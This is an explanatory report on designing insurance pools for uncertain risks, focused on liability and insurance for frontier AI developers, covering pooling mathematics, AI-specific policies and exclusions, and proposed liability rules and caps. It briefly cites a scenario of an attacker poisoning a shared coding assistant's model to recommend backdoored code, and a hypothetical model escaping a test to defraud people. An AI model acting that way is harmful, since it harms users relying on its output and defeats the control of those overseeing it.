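# Designing Insurance Pools for Risks with Uncertain Costs, Including Liability for Frontier AI

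## What an insurance pool does and why uncertain costs strain it

In an insurance pool, members, or insurers acting for them, put money or promises to pay into a common fund that covers any member's losses. Each member makes a small, certain payment in place of a large, uncertain loss. This works well for car accidents and house fires because insurers can predict next year's losses fairly closely from decades of claims records. Pools are much harder to design when nobody can estimate the losses well. Long-term care, floods, nuclear accidents, wildfires and terrorist attacks have all posed this problem, and governments and industries have built pools for them anyway, with mixed results. The liability of companies that train the most capable AI models is the newest candidate for such a pool.

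### How pooling works

An insurance pool might have 1,000 members, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a given year, independent of the other members' losses. Each member's expected loss, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, is $1,000 a year. On average, the pool has ten losses a year, totaling $1 million, so a yearly payment of $1,000 from each member covers the average year.

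Some years bring six losses, though, and others fifteen. The usual measure of that scatter is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. For the cost per member it is

L × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where L is the size of a loss, p its probability and n the number of members. For someone on their own (n = 1) this comes to about $9,950, ten times the expected loss. For 1,000 members it is about $315. A pool with a hundred times as many members has a tenth of the scatter.

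| Members | Losses expected per year | Standard deviation of cost per member | Payment per member that covers claims in at least 99 years out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | $315 | $1,800 |
| 10,000 | 100 | $99 | $1,240 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | $31 | $1,075 |

The last column matters most to the pool's manager. A fund with only $1,000 per member runs short in about four years out of ten, so it needs capital, which is money held beyond expected losses to pay claims in a bad year. The smallest pool in the table needs $800 of capital per member, and the largest needs only $75. Capital per member falls as the pool grows because of the law of large numbers. EBSCO's *Actuarial Statistics* quotes the economist Richard Zeckhauser's illustration: among 100,000 people who each face a 1% risk, 1,100 or more will have losses only one time in 1,000.

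A premium is the price a member pays for cover. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) lists the parts of a premium: the expected loss, a loading for chance fluctuations around it, a loading for possible error in the estimate, and the insurer's expenses. Both loadings are small in a big pool of independent members with a long claims history.

### What breaks the averaging

The example assumes that members' losses are independent. If a single cause with a 1% annual chance struck all 1,000 members at once, each member's expected loss would still be $1,000, but the pool would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the remaining one. The standard deviation per member would be $9,950, the same as without a pool, and adding members would only increase the payout in the bad year. Losses that strike many members at the same time, so that pooling does not average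 them out, are called correlated losses.

Most real risks lie somewhere in between, and even a small correlation limits how much pooling helps. If the correlation between any two members' losses is 0.01, the standard deviation never falls below about $995, however many people join. A pool of only 100 members with independent losses would also have a standard deviation of about $995.

Losses can be less correlated in practice than in theory. Biener and colleagues examined 994 cyber incidents from a database of publicly reported business losses between 1971 and 2009, and found that only 16.8% were linked to a loss at another firm. They still counted interrelated losses among the main obstacles to cyber insurance, since many firms run similar systems with the same weaknesses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more severe version of this problem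 in foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models on which other companies build their products. A fault in a foundation model reaches every business that relies on it simultaneously, and insurers have no obvious scale for measuring its severity, as they do with the physical intensity of a hurricane.

Very large, rare losses do similar harm even when they are independent. Suppose each of the 1,000 members has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of losing $100 million. Each member's expected annual loss is again $1,000, but the pool receives a claim only about once a century, and that claim equals a hundred years of contributions. The pool must hold that money from the first day, borrow it when the claim comes, or fail.

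Rare large losses also make the average loss hard to estimate. In the cyber data of Biener and colleagues, the median loss was $1.87 million and the mean was $40.5 million. One incident, a $13.3 billion money-laundering case at the Bank of China in 2005, makes up about a third of the total for all 994 incidents. Without it, the mean falls to roughly $27 million. Anyone who had set prices from the same records a year before that case would have had no way to know that a loss of this size was missing from them.

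The third difficulty is not knowing the odds. Economists distinguish risk, where the odds are known, from ambiguity, where the odds are unknown or experts dispute them. (Writers who follow the economist Frank Knight call ambiguity "uncertainty.") Gen Re, a company that insures insurers, explains the difference with two urns, an example it takes from Daniel Ellsberg. The first holds 20 marbles, one amber and the rest blue, so a bet on drawing amber has a 1 in 20 chance of winning and a fair price. The second holds 20 marbles behind frosted glass, in an unknown mix of amber and blue, and Gen Re says nobody can price the same bet on it.

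Insurers do quote prices for ambiguous risks, but they charge extra. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, attributes the surcharge to fear of the winner's curse. When several insurers with different estimates bid for the same business, the winner is likely to be the one that underestimated the risk most, so a prudent bidder adds a margin.

Adding members does not reduce ambiguity about the chance of loss. Suppose a pool charges each member $1,000 a year to cover what it believes is a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss, but the true chance is 2%. The expected shortfall is $1,000 per member, or $1 million a year with 1,000 members and $100 million with 100,000. Experience resolves the ambiguity if claims are frequent enough. A pool of 1,000 members that expected ten claims a year but received twenty would notice within a few years and could raise its price. If claims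 come once a century, nobody will ever collect enough of them to correct the estimate.

A pool can limit how much it promises to pay even when it doesn't know the odds of a loss. Gen Re imagines an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, $150 million a year in premiums and about $50 million a year in routine, well-understood claims. Of the policyholders, 4,000 use the same AI coding assistant, and an attacker poisons its underlying model so that the code it recommends contains a hidden backdoor. The insurer can't get a probability for this from claims records, but it can calculate the most it could owe. With a limit of $2 million each, the 4,000 policies come to $8 billion, more than fifty years of premiums. If the contract pays at most $100,000 per policy for losses that spread from a shared software source, the maximum drops to $400 million, whatever the probability. This is sound advice for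 an insurer, which is the perspective Gen Re takes, but the rest of the loss stays with the policyholders or, in the case of liability cover, may fall on the people they have harmed.

### How members behave

The difficulties so far would exist even if every member were honest and careful. Three more come from incentives.

Adverse selection is the tendency of higher-risk people or firms to buy cover while lower-risk ones stay out. If half the members of the example pool have a 0.5% chance of loss and half a 1.5% chance, a uniform price of $1,000 is twice the first group's expected loss, and many of them will leave. The pool then has to charge close to $1,500.

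Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss, and it grows with the amount of cover. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that it is usually worse in liability insurance than in insurance of one's own person or property, because people who could get hurt themselves have a reason to be careful even when they are insured.

A firm is judgment-proof when its assets are smaller than the damages a court could order it to pay. A company worth $1 billion that might cause $20 billion of harm can lose only $1 billion, so it takes too little care. It also has no reason to buy insurance for damages it would never pay. Trout cites studies of environmental liability that found this effect, and one in which compulsory insurance helped.

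### Which risks are insurable

In 1982 Baruch Berliner set out nine criteria that researchers still use to decide whether a risk is insurable. In the version that Biener and colleagues give, the first five are actuarial, the next two concern the market, and the last two concern society:

1. Losses occur at random and independently, and insurers can estimate their probability.
2. The largest possible loss from one event does not threaten the insurer's solvency.
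3. The average loss per event is moderate.
4. Loss events are numerous enough each year.
5. Moral hazard and adverse selection are not excessive.
6. The premium recovers the insurer's costs and is affordable.
7. Buyers find the limits on cover acceptable.
8. The cover fits public policy and social values.
9. The law permits the cover.

NAMIC, a trade association of American insurers, adds that the pool should run over a short period, so that one year's premiums pay for one year's losses. Long-term care insurance is far from meeting this condition, since members may pay premiums for decades before they claim.

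Whether an AI risk counts as insurable depends heavily on how the risk is defined. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023) applied the nine criteria to a medical diagnosis product and rated its losses as independent. Leung and colleagues used a condensed list of six criteria and found that false output from AI models met all six. The failure of a foundation model shared by many firms did not meet the criteria for independence, size of the largest loss, and price. It failed on price because a premium that covered the worst correlated loss would be more than any buyer would pay. These ratings are judgments and do not rest on claims data, which hardly exist yet. But they make it implausible that all AI risks are insurable or that none are.

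### Three tests for a pool

Berliner's sixth criterion contains a conflict, since a price that recovers costs may be more than people can afford. For public schemes, it helps to separate three tests. A pool is self-sustaining if it can pay all claims and costs over time from members' payments alone. It is sound if it charges prices that reflect risk and holds or can call on enough money to pay claims in nearly every foreseeable year. It is affordable if the people it is meant to cover can and will pay the price.

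The pool of 100,000 independent members passes all three tests at $1,075 a year, if its members can afford it. Correlation, very large losses and ambiguity all raise the capital a pool needs but not its members' incomes, so at some point the pool will fail at least one of the tests.

The designers can charge the full price, which keeps the pool self-sustaining and sound but leaves many of the intended members without cover. They can keep it sound and affordable if taxpayers make up the difference, either with a yearly subsidy or with a promise to pay the largest losses, but then the pool is no longer self-sustaining. Or they can set a low price, take no outside money and hold too little capital. Such a pool may look healthy for years, but in a bad year it pays claimants late, out of contributions that members have yet to make, and may not pay them in full. This third option is the tempting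 one when the odds are in dispute, because an optimistic estimate makes the pool look sound.

A designer can also cover less, as in Gen Re's example. That can be sensible, but it only seems to avoid the choice, because somebody still bears the uncovered loss.

Liability for frontier AI, meaning the damages that developers of the most capable general-purpose models might owe to people they harm, is hard to insure in almost every respect. There are only a handful of such developers, so the law of large numbers does little to make losses predictable. The largest events have no claims record; Gen Re observed in August 2026 that they had not yet occurred at scale. One faulty model could injure the customers of thousands of businesses at once. Trout argued in 2024 that the size and uncertainty of the risk would make premiums prohibitive unless the law capped liability, and that developers were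 to some extent judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay all the damages they might owe. In the 2025 article Trout, who works for an AI insurer, examined the second claim by asking which developers could survive damages of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay and small start-ups could not, while for OpenAI and Anthropic it depended on whether investors would put in more money. Company finances in this industry go out of date within months, so these findings about particular firms deserve little weight. The gap in developers' ability to pay is more likely to last, and it is a problem for a pool because the developers best able to contribute have the least need to join.

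## What AI developers can and cannot insure today

A pool for developers' liability is worth building only if ordinary insurers leave a gap in cover, and in late 2026 that gap was wide. Insurers and brokers had reported cover in the tens or low hundreds of millions of dollars, while one developer had already settled a single lawsuit for $1.5 billion.

### How much cover developers can buy

The best-known figure is OpenAI's coverage of about $300 million for emerging AI risks, which the Financial Times reported in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That figure is a year old, and Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that the newspaper's sources disagreed about it, so $300 million is more of an upper figure. OpenAI was also considering self-insurance, which would mean paying claims from the roughly $60 billion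 it had raised from investors.

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, a copyright class action by authors. Its insurance did not cover the full sum, so it had to pay part of it from its own money. The company disclosed the shortfall in the prospectus for its share offering, as Curs de Guvernare reported in *Prospectul de listare a Anthropic conține peste 90 de pagini*.

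Developers could not easily buy more cover, either. In an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article, republished by the Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a spokesman for the reinsurer Munich Re said its policy for errors by AI models had a limit of $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the specialist insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers wanted billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but nobody sold it. Nick Studer of the broker Marsh said there was too little capacity to cover every risk the AI boom had created, but that this was changing. The published limits support both men's accounts, although both work in insurance and have some reason to stress the shortage.

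Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. In passages that the National Law Review quotes, the company warns that any single insurer, and potentially the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It calls the market for AI-specific insurance "nascent and evolving" and says it may be unable to get some cover on reasonable terms, or at all. These warnings are weak evidence on their own, and weaker than the shortfall on the *Bartz* settlement, which has already happened. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of.

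The same prospectus makes part of Trout's 2025 analysis out of date. In that analysis, Anthropic could survive $20 billion in damages only with new money from investors. At the end of June 2026, the company held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to figures from the filing quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It could now pay $20 billion without insurance, though not all of its reserves are available, since it also owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of it.

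Insurers do offer coverage written specifically for AI, most of it launched since 2025. The table combines Leung and colleagues' catalogue with later announcements and Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. A dash means these sources give no limit.

| Seller | What it covers | Highest limit | Available from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | AI models that perform worse than guaranteed | $50 million | 2018 |
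| Armilla | Model errors and failures of AI agents | $25 million | April 2025 |
| AIUC (Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company) | False output, copyright infringement and data leaks by AI agents | $50 million | July 2025 |
| Testudo | Lawsuits against mid-sized and large firms that use generative AI | – | January 2026 |
| HSB (part of Munich Re) | Injury, property damage and advertising claims against small businesses | – | March 2026 |
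| Cowbell | Small and mid-sized firms that use AI agents | – | January 2027 |

Many of these policies cover businesses that use AI. They offer little protection to a company that trains a frontier model and might face claims from all of those businesses at once.

### What insurers are excluding

Some insurers are launching AI policies, while others are excluding AI from policies that businesses already hold. The main such policy is commercial general liability, which pays when a business injures someone, damages their property, or harms them through its advertising, for example by defamation. Most American insurers write it on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. In July 2025, ISO published optional exclusions for generative AI, effective January 2026.

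The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, so a business would still have cover if its AI system physically hurt someone. A third form, CG 35 08, applies to harm from products already sold and work already finished. According to Carrier Management (2026), it removes cover for bodily injury and property damage.

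Verisk defines generative AI as a machine-learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video or code. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* includes the full definition. An exclusion for harm "arising out of" generative AI can apply even when AI played only a small part. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one cost estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the claim.

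Reports differ on which policies the count of exclusions includes. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* refers to 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies by mid-2026. The number matches a count by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. According to Rosanes, who describes that count in more detail, Trades Coverage found 4,078 filing records in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force, and they apply to umbrella, package and professional liability policies as well as general liability.

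A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, so the count of filings doesn't show how many policies contain one. AIG files the standard forms automatically and said in late 2025 that it had no plans to use its AI exclusions. Bloomberg Law still calls the rollout limited. But the count leaves out insurers in the non-admitted market, which don't file their forms with state regulators, so actual activity is probably higher.

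Some insurers go further than Verisk. W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*. The specialist insurer Mosaic covers some software with embedded AI but declines to cover large language models, which its head of cyber insurance in Europe called "too much of a black box".

Exclusions in customers' policies also affect AI developers. A business that has lost its cover for AI accidents must pay for them itself, so it has more reason to try to recover the money from the company that supplied the model.

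Most policies currently neither explicitly cover AI nor exclude it. The broker Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this "silent" category, and AIUC reached a similar figure in a report it wrote with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Insurers have mostly not charged for this exposure. A business with an AI loss may find that its old policy covers it, or it may face a long dispute. Nobody can calculate how much AI risk the insurance industry is carrying in total.

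### What the market studies found

RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) studied the market as a whole, using records of AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws, and the policy forms that insurers file in the admitted market. It examined whether insurers were excluding AI, amending their policies, offering explicit cover, or leaving AI unmentioned. Misinformation was the most common type of incident, and the lawsuits were concentrated in intellectual property. RAND also identified five ways AI losses could accumulate across lines of insurance, so that an insurer might pay for them under several kinds of policy.

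The mismatch between incidents and lawsuits makes a developer's liability hard to price. Insurers are learning mostly about copyright, because that is what people sue over, and copyright claims are a poor guide to the cost of a model that helps injure thousands of people. The filings RAND chose also leave out the non-admitted market, where insurers sell several of the new AI products.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, giving 1,430 combinations. For each one, three people independently judged from public material whether the product explicitly covered the threat, excluded it, left it unclear, or did not address it. Products addressed the threat in only 461 combinations, of which 243 were explicit cover, 127 were unclear and 91 were exclusions.

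These results make cover look more common than it is. The researchers counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, whatever the contract said, and they treat the result as an upper limit. They also chose the 26 products themselves, and 14 of those were AI policies. The more useful finding is that no product in the catalogue covered the combined losses from the failure of a model that many firms share, though a few might pay one customer's claim.

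The coverage insurers offer also bears little relation to what goes wrong. In a companion paper, the researchers compared the threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions diverge from a model's training data, but none of the incidents involved it. Three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may occur without making the news, but the comparison suggests that the number of policies on sale is a poor measure of how much harm they would pay for.

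### How one model could cause thousands of claims

With an ordinary liability claim, one company makes a mistake and its insurer pays. aicentral, in *The coverage gap*, cites Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. What they cannot price is a mistake by one AI provider that reaches all of its customers. An invented example shows how that might unfold:

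1. Five thousand businesses build products on the same model, among them hospitals, law firms and builders.
2. The developer releases an update that makes the model give wrong answers to one type of request. A security flaw in its servers, or a regulator's order to withdraw the model, could also hit every customer at once.
3. All 5,000 products go wrong on the same day, and people act on the bad output before anyone notices.
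4. Those people claim against the businesses. The businesses turn to whichever policy fits the harm: professional liability for bad advice, cyber insurance for leaked data, general liability for an injury.
5. An insurer that sold several of these policies to many of the businesses has to pay on all of them together. A reinsurer standing behind several such insurers pays a share of each one's losses.
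6. Businesses whose policies exclude AI, and insurers that have paid, try to recover their money from the developer.

If 5,000 claims average $500,000 each, no single claim is remarkable, but the total is $2.5 billion. A developer's $300 million of insurance would cover 12% of that. Insurers normally protect themselves by spreading their business across industries and regions, but that doesn't help when a hospital in Ohio and a builder in Spain rely on the same model.

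Munich Re manages the danger by capping what it pays under each guarantee, charging by volume of use, and requiring regular reports so that it can spot a cluster of failures early. As in Gen Re's example, customers bear the rest of the loss.

Nobody knows how much damage an AI catastrophe could cause. AIUC, which sells AI insurance, estimated that one could cause around $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Some people in the industry dismiss warnings like this one as overblown and part of a sales campaign. The estimate is best treated as a scenario for testing a pool's design.

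### The comparison with cyber insurance

On an optimistic view, AI exclusions are an early stage of a market in which insurers are working out what they are selling, as they did with cyber insurance. Older business policies did not mention cyberattacks, so insurers were exposed to losses they had never priced. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, the Lloyd's insurance market in London required its insurers to either cover or exclude cyber losses explicitly, and by 2020 the rule applied to all property reinsurance. Insurers had also lost heavily on early cyber policies. They raised prices, narrowed the cover and built better models, and a separate cyber insurance market grew.

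There is some evidence for this. Five of the six products in the table date from 2025 or later, and Armilla raised its limit to $25 million within a year of its launch. In October 2026 Marsh told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to go elsewhere if they did. Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic* reports the argument of Jaymin Kim, also of Marsh, that AI is a new way for familiar harms to happen rather than a separate kind of risk. If she is right, existing policies could cover much of the risk from AI.

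The analogy is weaker in other respects. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, and companies are adopting AI much faster. When the Insurance Services Office dealt with cyber risk in general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber cover, but Trades Coverage found no comparable product in the admitted market for contractors who lose their AI cover. Cyber policies also usually exclude bodily injury and physical damage, two of the harms that could make a frontier developer's liability very large.

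Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen points out that cyber losses often start with an attacker, whereas an AI system can cause harm when nobody has tampered with it (summarised in Homeland Security News Wire, *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*). He considers operational errors insurable if they have a clear cause and a limited cost. He is much more doubtful about failures that hit many organizations at once, losses where responsibility is unclear, and extreme events with little history. The cyber precedent is therefore good evidence that insurers will cover more everyday AI losses, but not that they will cover the largest ones.

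### Telling a temporary gap from a lasting one

Gaps in coverage that exist because insurers lack claims data or clear definitions should shrink as claims come in, with limits rising and exclusions narrowing. More data may not help when insurers hold back because one event could bankrupt them, since it may only confirm that risk.

Leung and colleagues suggest what to watch for in the next year or two. Signs of a lasting gap would include insurers putting special caps on losses from any one model provider, excluding such losses altogether, or leaving industries that depend on a few models to set up captives, which are insurance companies owned by the firms they insure. If a big provider failed and caused widespread losses, but the insurance market carried on much as before, that would suggest people had overestimated the problem. Another sign, probably the most direct one for developers, is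 the largest coverage limit a frontier company can buy.

The insurance gap for losses below roughly $20 billion, Trout's ceiling for one company, may be temporary. If OpenAI's reported $300 million in coverage doubled every year, it would reach that ceiling in about six years, which would be fast but not impossible. In the meantime, the richest developers can pay many such claims themselves. A $100 billion loss is five times the ceiling, so ordinary market growth up to that ceiling would not cover it. The case for a permanent pool is therefore strongest for losses above $20 billion. For smaller losses, the case depends on whether a pool would do better than a growing market or protect people harmed by developers without Anthropic's cash.

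## Deciding who is liable, for what, and up to what sum

A liability pool pays only for harm that someone legally owes damages for, so if a developer owes nothing for an accident, the pool pays nothing, however many people were hurt. Lawmakers therefore determine much of a pool's cost when they decide whether victims must prove fault, who has to pay, which events create liability, and whether damages are capped.

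In the United States, these questions mostly fall under state tort law, the law of civil wrongs. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) thinks some tort liability almost certainly applies to frontier developers already, but courts and legislatures have yet to work out the details. He would shield developers from some lawsuits if they pass safety audits. Trout would hold developers liable for catastrophes up to a cap, even if they were not careless, and would require them to carry insurance. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, wrote a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), which has no cap on liability and does not require insurance.

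| | Trout | Future of Life Institute | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must victims prove fault? | No | No | Depends on existing law |
| Who pays? | The developer alone | Any frontier developer that helped build the model | The developer, but not for misuse by others if it is certified |
| For which events? | Catastrophes and near misses | Harm above set thresholds | Any harm that tort law covers |
| Is there a maximum? | Yes, well above what developers could pay themselves | No | No |
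| Is insurance compulsory? | Yes | No | No |

### Negligence or strict liability

Under negligence, a victim must show that the developer took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, it is enough that the developer's model caused the harm. A pool's expected payment under negligence is

chance of harm × chance that victims prove fault × damages

and strict liability removes the middle term. Motor insurers know that term well from thousands of verdicts. Nobody knows it for frontier AI, because no court has said what reasonable care in training a model looks like. Take a 1% annual chance of $10 billion in harm. Strict liability costs the pool an expected $100 million a year. Negligence costs it $20 million if victims win one case in five and $80 million if they win four in five. Strict liability is the more expensive rule but the easier one to price.

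Strict liability isn't automatically predictable. Ball describes how American courts in the 1960s began to apply strict liability to products and relaxed the standard for proving negligence. By the 1980s, day care providers and makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment could not afford insurance or could not get it. Ball attributes this to uncertainty about what courts would do. Strict liability also doesn't stop juries from awarding very different sums for similar injuries.

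Strict liability gives developers better incentives than negligence does where precautions are hard to see from outside. Suppose a safeguard costs $40 million a year and would halve the 1% annual chance of a $10 billion loss, saving $50 million a year in expected harm. A developer that must pay for all the harm will buy it. Under negligence, the developer gains from buying it only if a court would call its absence unreasonable, and the court may never learn that the safeguard was available. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot be expected to prove negligence when a few laboratories hold the evidence about design, training and safety choices.

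As a milder alternative, the institute has also written a companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026). It would class frontier models as products, so victims would have to show a defect. Courts currently disagree about whether a model is a product, so even this bill would remove some uncertainty.

All these rules apply after harm has occurred. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that this kind of liability is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check beforehand that developers are investigating risks properly. His argument supports adding regulation to liability rather than choosing a negligence rule.

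### One liable party or several

Suppose a model's faulty instructions cause a $10 billion accident at a chemical plant. The victims could sue the developer, the cloud company that hosted the model, the software firm that built the product around it, and the plant's owner. Each of the four needs insurance in case it has to pay the full amount, so insurers may have to commit up to $40 billion of cover to a $10 billion loss. If only the developer can be liable, they commit $10 billion.

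Lawyers call this channeling, and it is why Trout wants liability to be exclusive. It cuts litigation and makes insurers' capacity go further, which matters because the largest published limit for an AI policy is $50 million. The drawback is that everyone else loses a reason to be careful. In response, Trout draws on studies suggesting that operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous and as developers come to know much more about them than operators do. This argument is plausible when an agent works on its own, but less so when a plant owner has ignored a warning to keep the model away from the control system.

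The Future of Life Institute's bill makes the whole "chain of development" liable, meaning every frontier developer whose work contributed to the capability or release that led to the harm. Their liability is joint and several, so victims can collect the whole sum from any one of them. That developer must then recover shares from the others according to each one's part in causing the harm. A developer that releases model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving any model derived from them.

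Businesses further down the chain are exempt, and contracts that make them reimburse the developer are void. But the exemption covers only claims under the new law, so the plant's owner could still face an ordinary negligence suit. This risk preserves the owner's incentive to take care, but the owner still needs its own insurance, so most of the saving from channeling disappears.

Joint liability protects victims when one of the developers cannot pay, but it also shifts the cost toward whoever has the most money. Ball cites Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese start-up and built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a firm used Manus in a way that injured people, he argues, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, regardless of how much it had contributed.

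Requiring rich developers to pay for poorer developers' mistakes in some cases could help a pool form. Rich developers ordinarily have little need to join one, but this liability gives them a reason to want poorer developers to contribute in advance.

### Trading lawsuits for audits

Ball's proposal concerns harm that a customer causes by misusing a model, such as a fraud or a cyberattack. It would work as follows:

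1. A government commission licenses private bodies to set safety standards.
2. A developer that chooses to join has an audit from one of these bodies every year.
3. While it holds a certificate, victims of misuse by others cannot sue it in tort.
4. It loses that protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws the certificate.
5. If the commission revokes a private body's license, every developer that the body certified loses protection together.

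The last rule is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient auditor. Developers would remain liable for their own use of their models, for example if a model escaped from a test and defrauded people.

Ball compares AI to the telephone and to electricity. Phone companies do not compensate victims of phone fraud, and electric utilities pay for fires that their power lines start but not for what customers do with the electricity. He argues that intelligence underlies everything people do, so almost any misuse of it is "foreseeable", and a developer liable for all foreseeable misuse would be answerable for the wrongdoing of a whole society. This argument has some merit, but the same paper lists monitoring for illicit requests and making models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. Phone companies have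 no comparable ability to recognize a fraud and refuse to take part.

The details of the protection matter more to a pool than the principle. Full protection would eliminate most misuse claims against developers, and victims could recover only from the person who misused the model, who will rarely have much money. Ball also offers a variant in which full protection stops at, say, $500 million of property damage. Above that, the developer would have either no protection or a presumption of reasonable care that victims could rebut. This variant would remove the everyday claims but leave the largest ones, which commercial insurers are least able to cover.

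### Which events count

Trout calls the trigger a "Critical AI Occurrence", meaning an event that causes, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The definition could be based on a sum of money, particular technical failures, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the kind of target (such as critical infrastructure), but Trout does not choose among these.

The Future of Life Institute's bill applies when a frontier model causes at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill does not list purely financial losses, such as the cost of bad legal advice.

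Numbers like these are easy for a pool to check, but a small difference in harm can change which rules apply. Families can rely on strict liability if an accident kills 100 people, but only on ordinary law if it kills 99. The bill also adds up a developer's separate accidents over any 12 months, so a death in January can become part of a "catastrophic harm" in December. A pool would have to hold money for claims without knowing which rules would apply to them. The infrastructure test has no numerical threshold. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident" and how much cover incidents of different severity should get.

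Trout includes near misses, which gives developers a reason to fix a weakness before it kills anyone. Someone must then judge what "easily could have" happened, and two insurers could disagree about the same event. A pool pays only for the damage that occurred, so the amounts at stake in a near miss are usually small.

A pool needs a narrower trigger than a regulator does, because the pool has to apply its trigger to harm that has already happened and defend the result in court. The FRONTIER Act (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control of a model as "critical safety incidents" even if nobody is hurt. That makes sense for a list of warning signs but would be a poor trigger for paying claims. Anthropic's draft federal bill, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes it, would let a judge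 halt a model before it had hurt anyone, if there was a foreseeable danger that it would soon kill or badly injure over 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

### What a cap does

A cap fixes the pool's largest possible payment in advance, and the lack of a known maximum is the main problem for insurers considering frontier AI. Trout gives four reasons for a cap. First, premiums would be prohibitive without one. Second, bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so victims are better off with a cap set well above what it could pay and compulsory insurance up to that level. Third, raising the cap much beyond about $200 billion would probably lead developers to do less rather than take more care. Fourth, AI may bring wide benefits, which justifies keeping insurance affordable.

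The bankruptcy argument works for small firms. If a start-up is worth $5 billion, a $20 billion cap takes nothing from its victims, and compulsory insurance up to $20 billion gives them four times as much to collect. But Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, so the same cap would shield more than $110 billion from victims' claims. A cap well above what Anthropic could pay would now have to be at least six or seven times the roughly $20 billion that Trout thought commercial insurers could cover for one firm. The argument was sounder in 2024, when developers had less money. Trout offers no data for the $200 billion figure, so it is best read as a guess about the point at which extra liability stops making developers more careful.

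A cap is also a subsidy. If a developer has a yearly chance p of causing a loss L, and the cap is C, the cap is worth

p × (L − C)

to the developer each year. With a $20 billion cap and a possible loss of $100 billion, that comes to $80 million a year if the chance is 1 in 1,000. The subsidy appears in no government budget, because nobody pays it until the accident happens. Then either the victims bear the excess or taxpayers do. It is also badly aimed: a developer with ten times the chance of causing a catastrophe gets ten times the subsidy.

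Even without a cap, governments would carry part of the risk because, as Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, they cannot credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help or to let a critical industry fail. A cap at least makes that exposure explicit, so the government can charge for it.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 protects American nuclear plants by capping liability for a reactor accident at the most insurance the industry can obtain, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell valued the cap at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes, in a 1998 comment on that work, put it at about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008.

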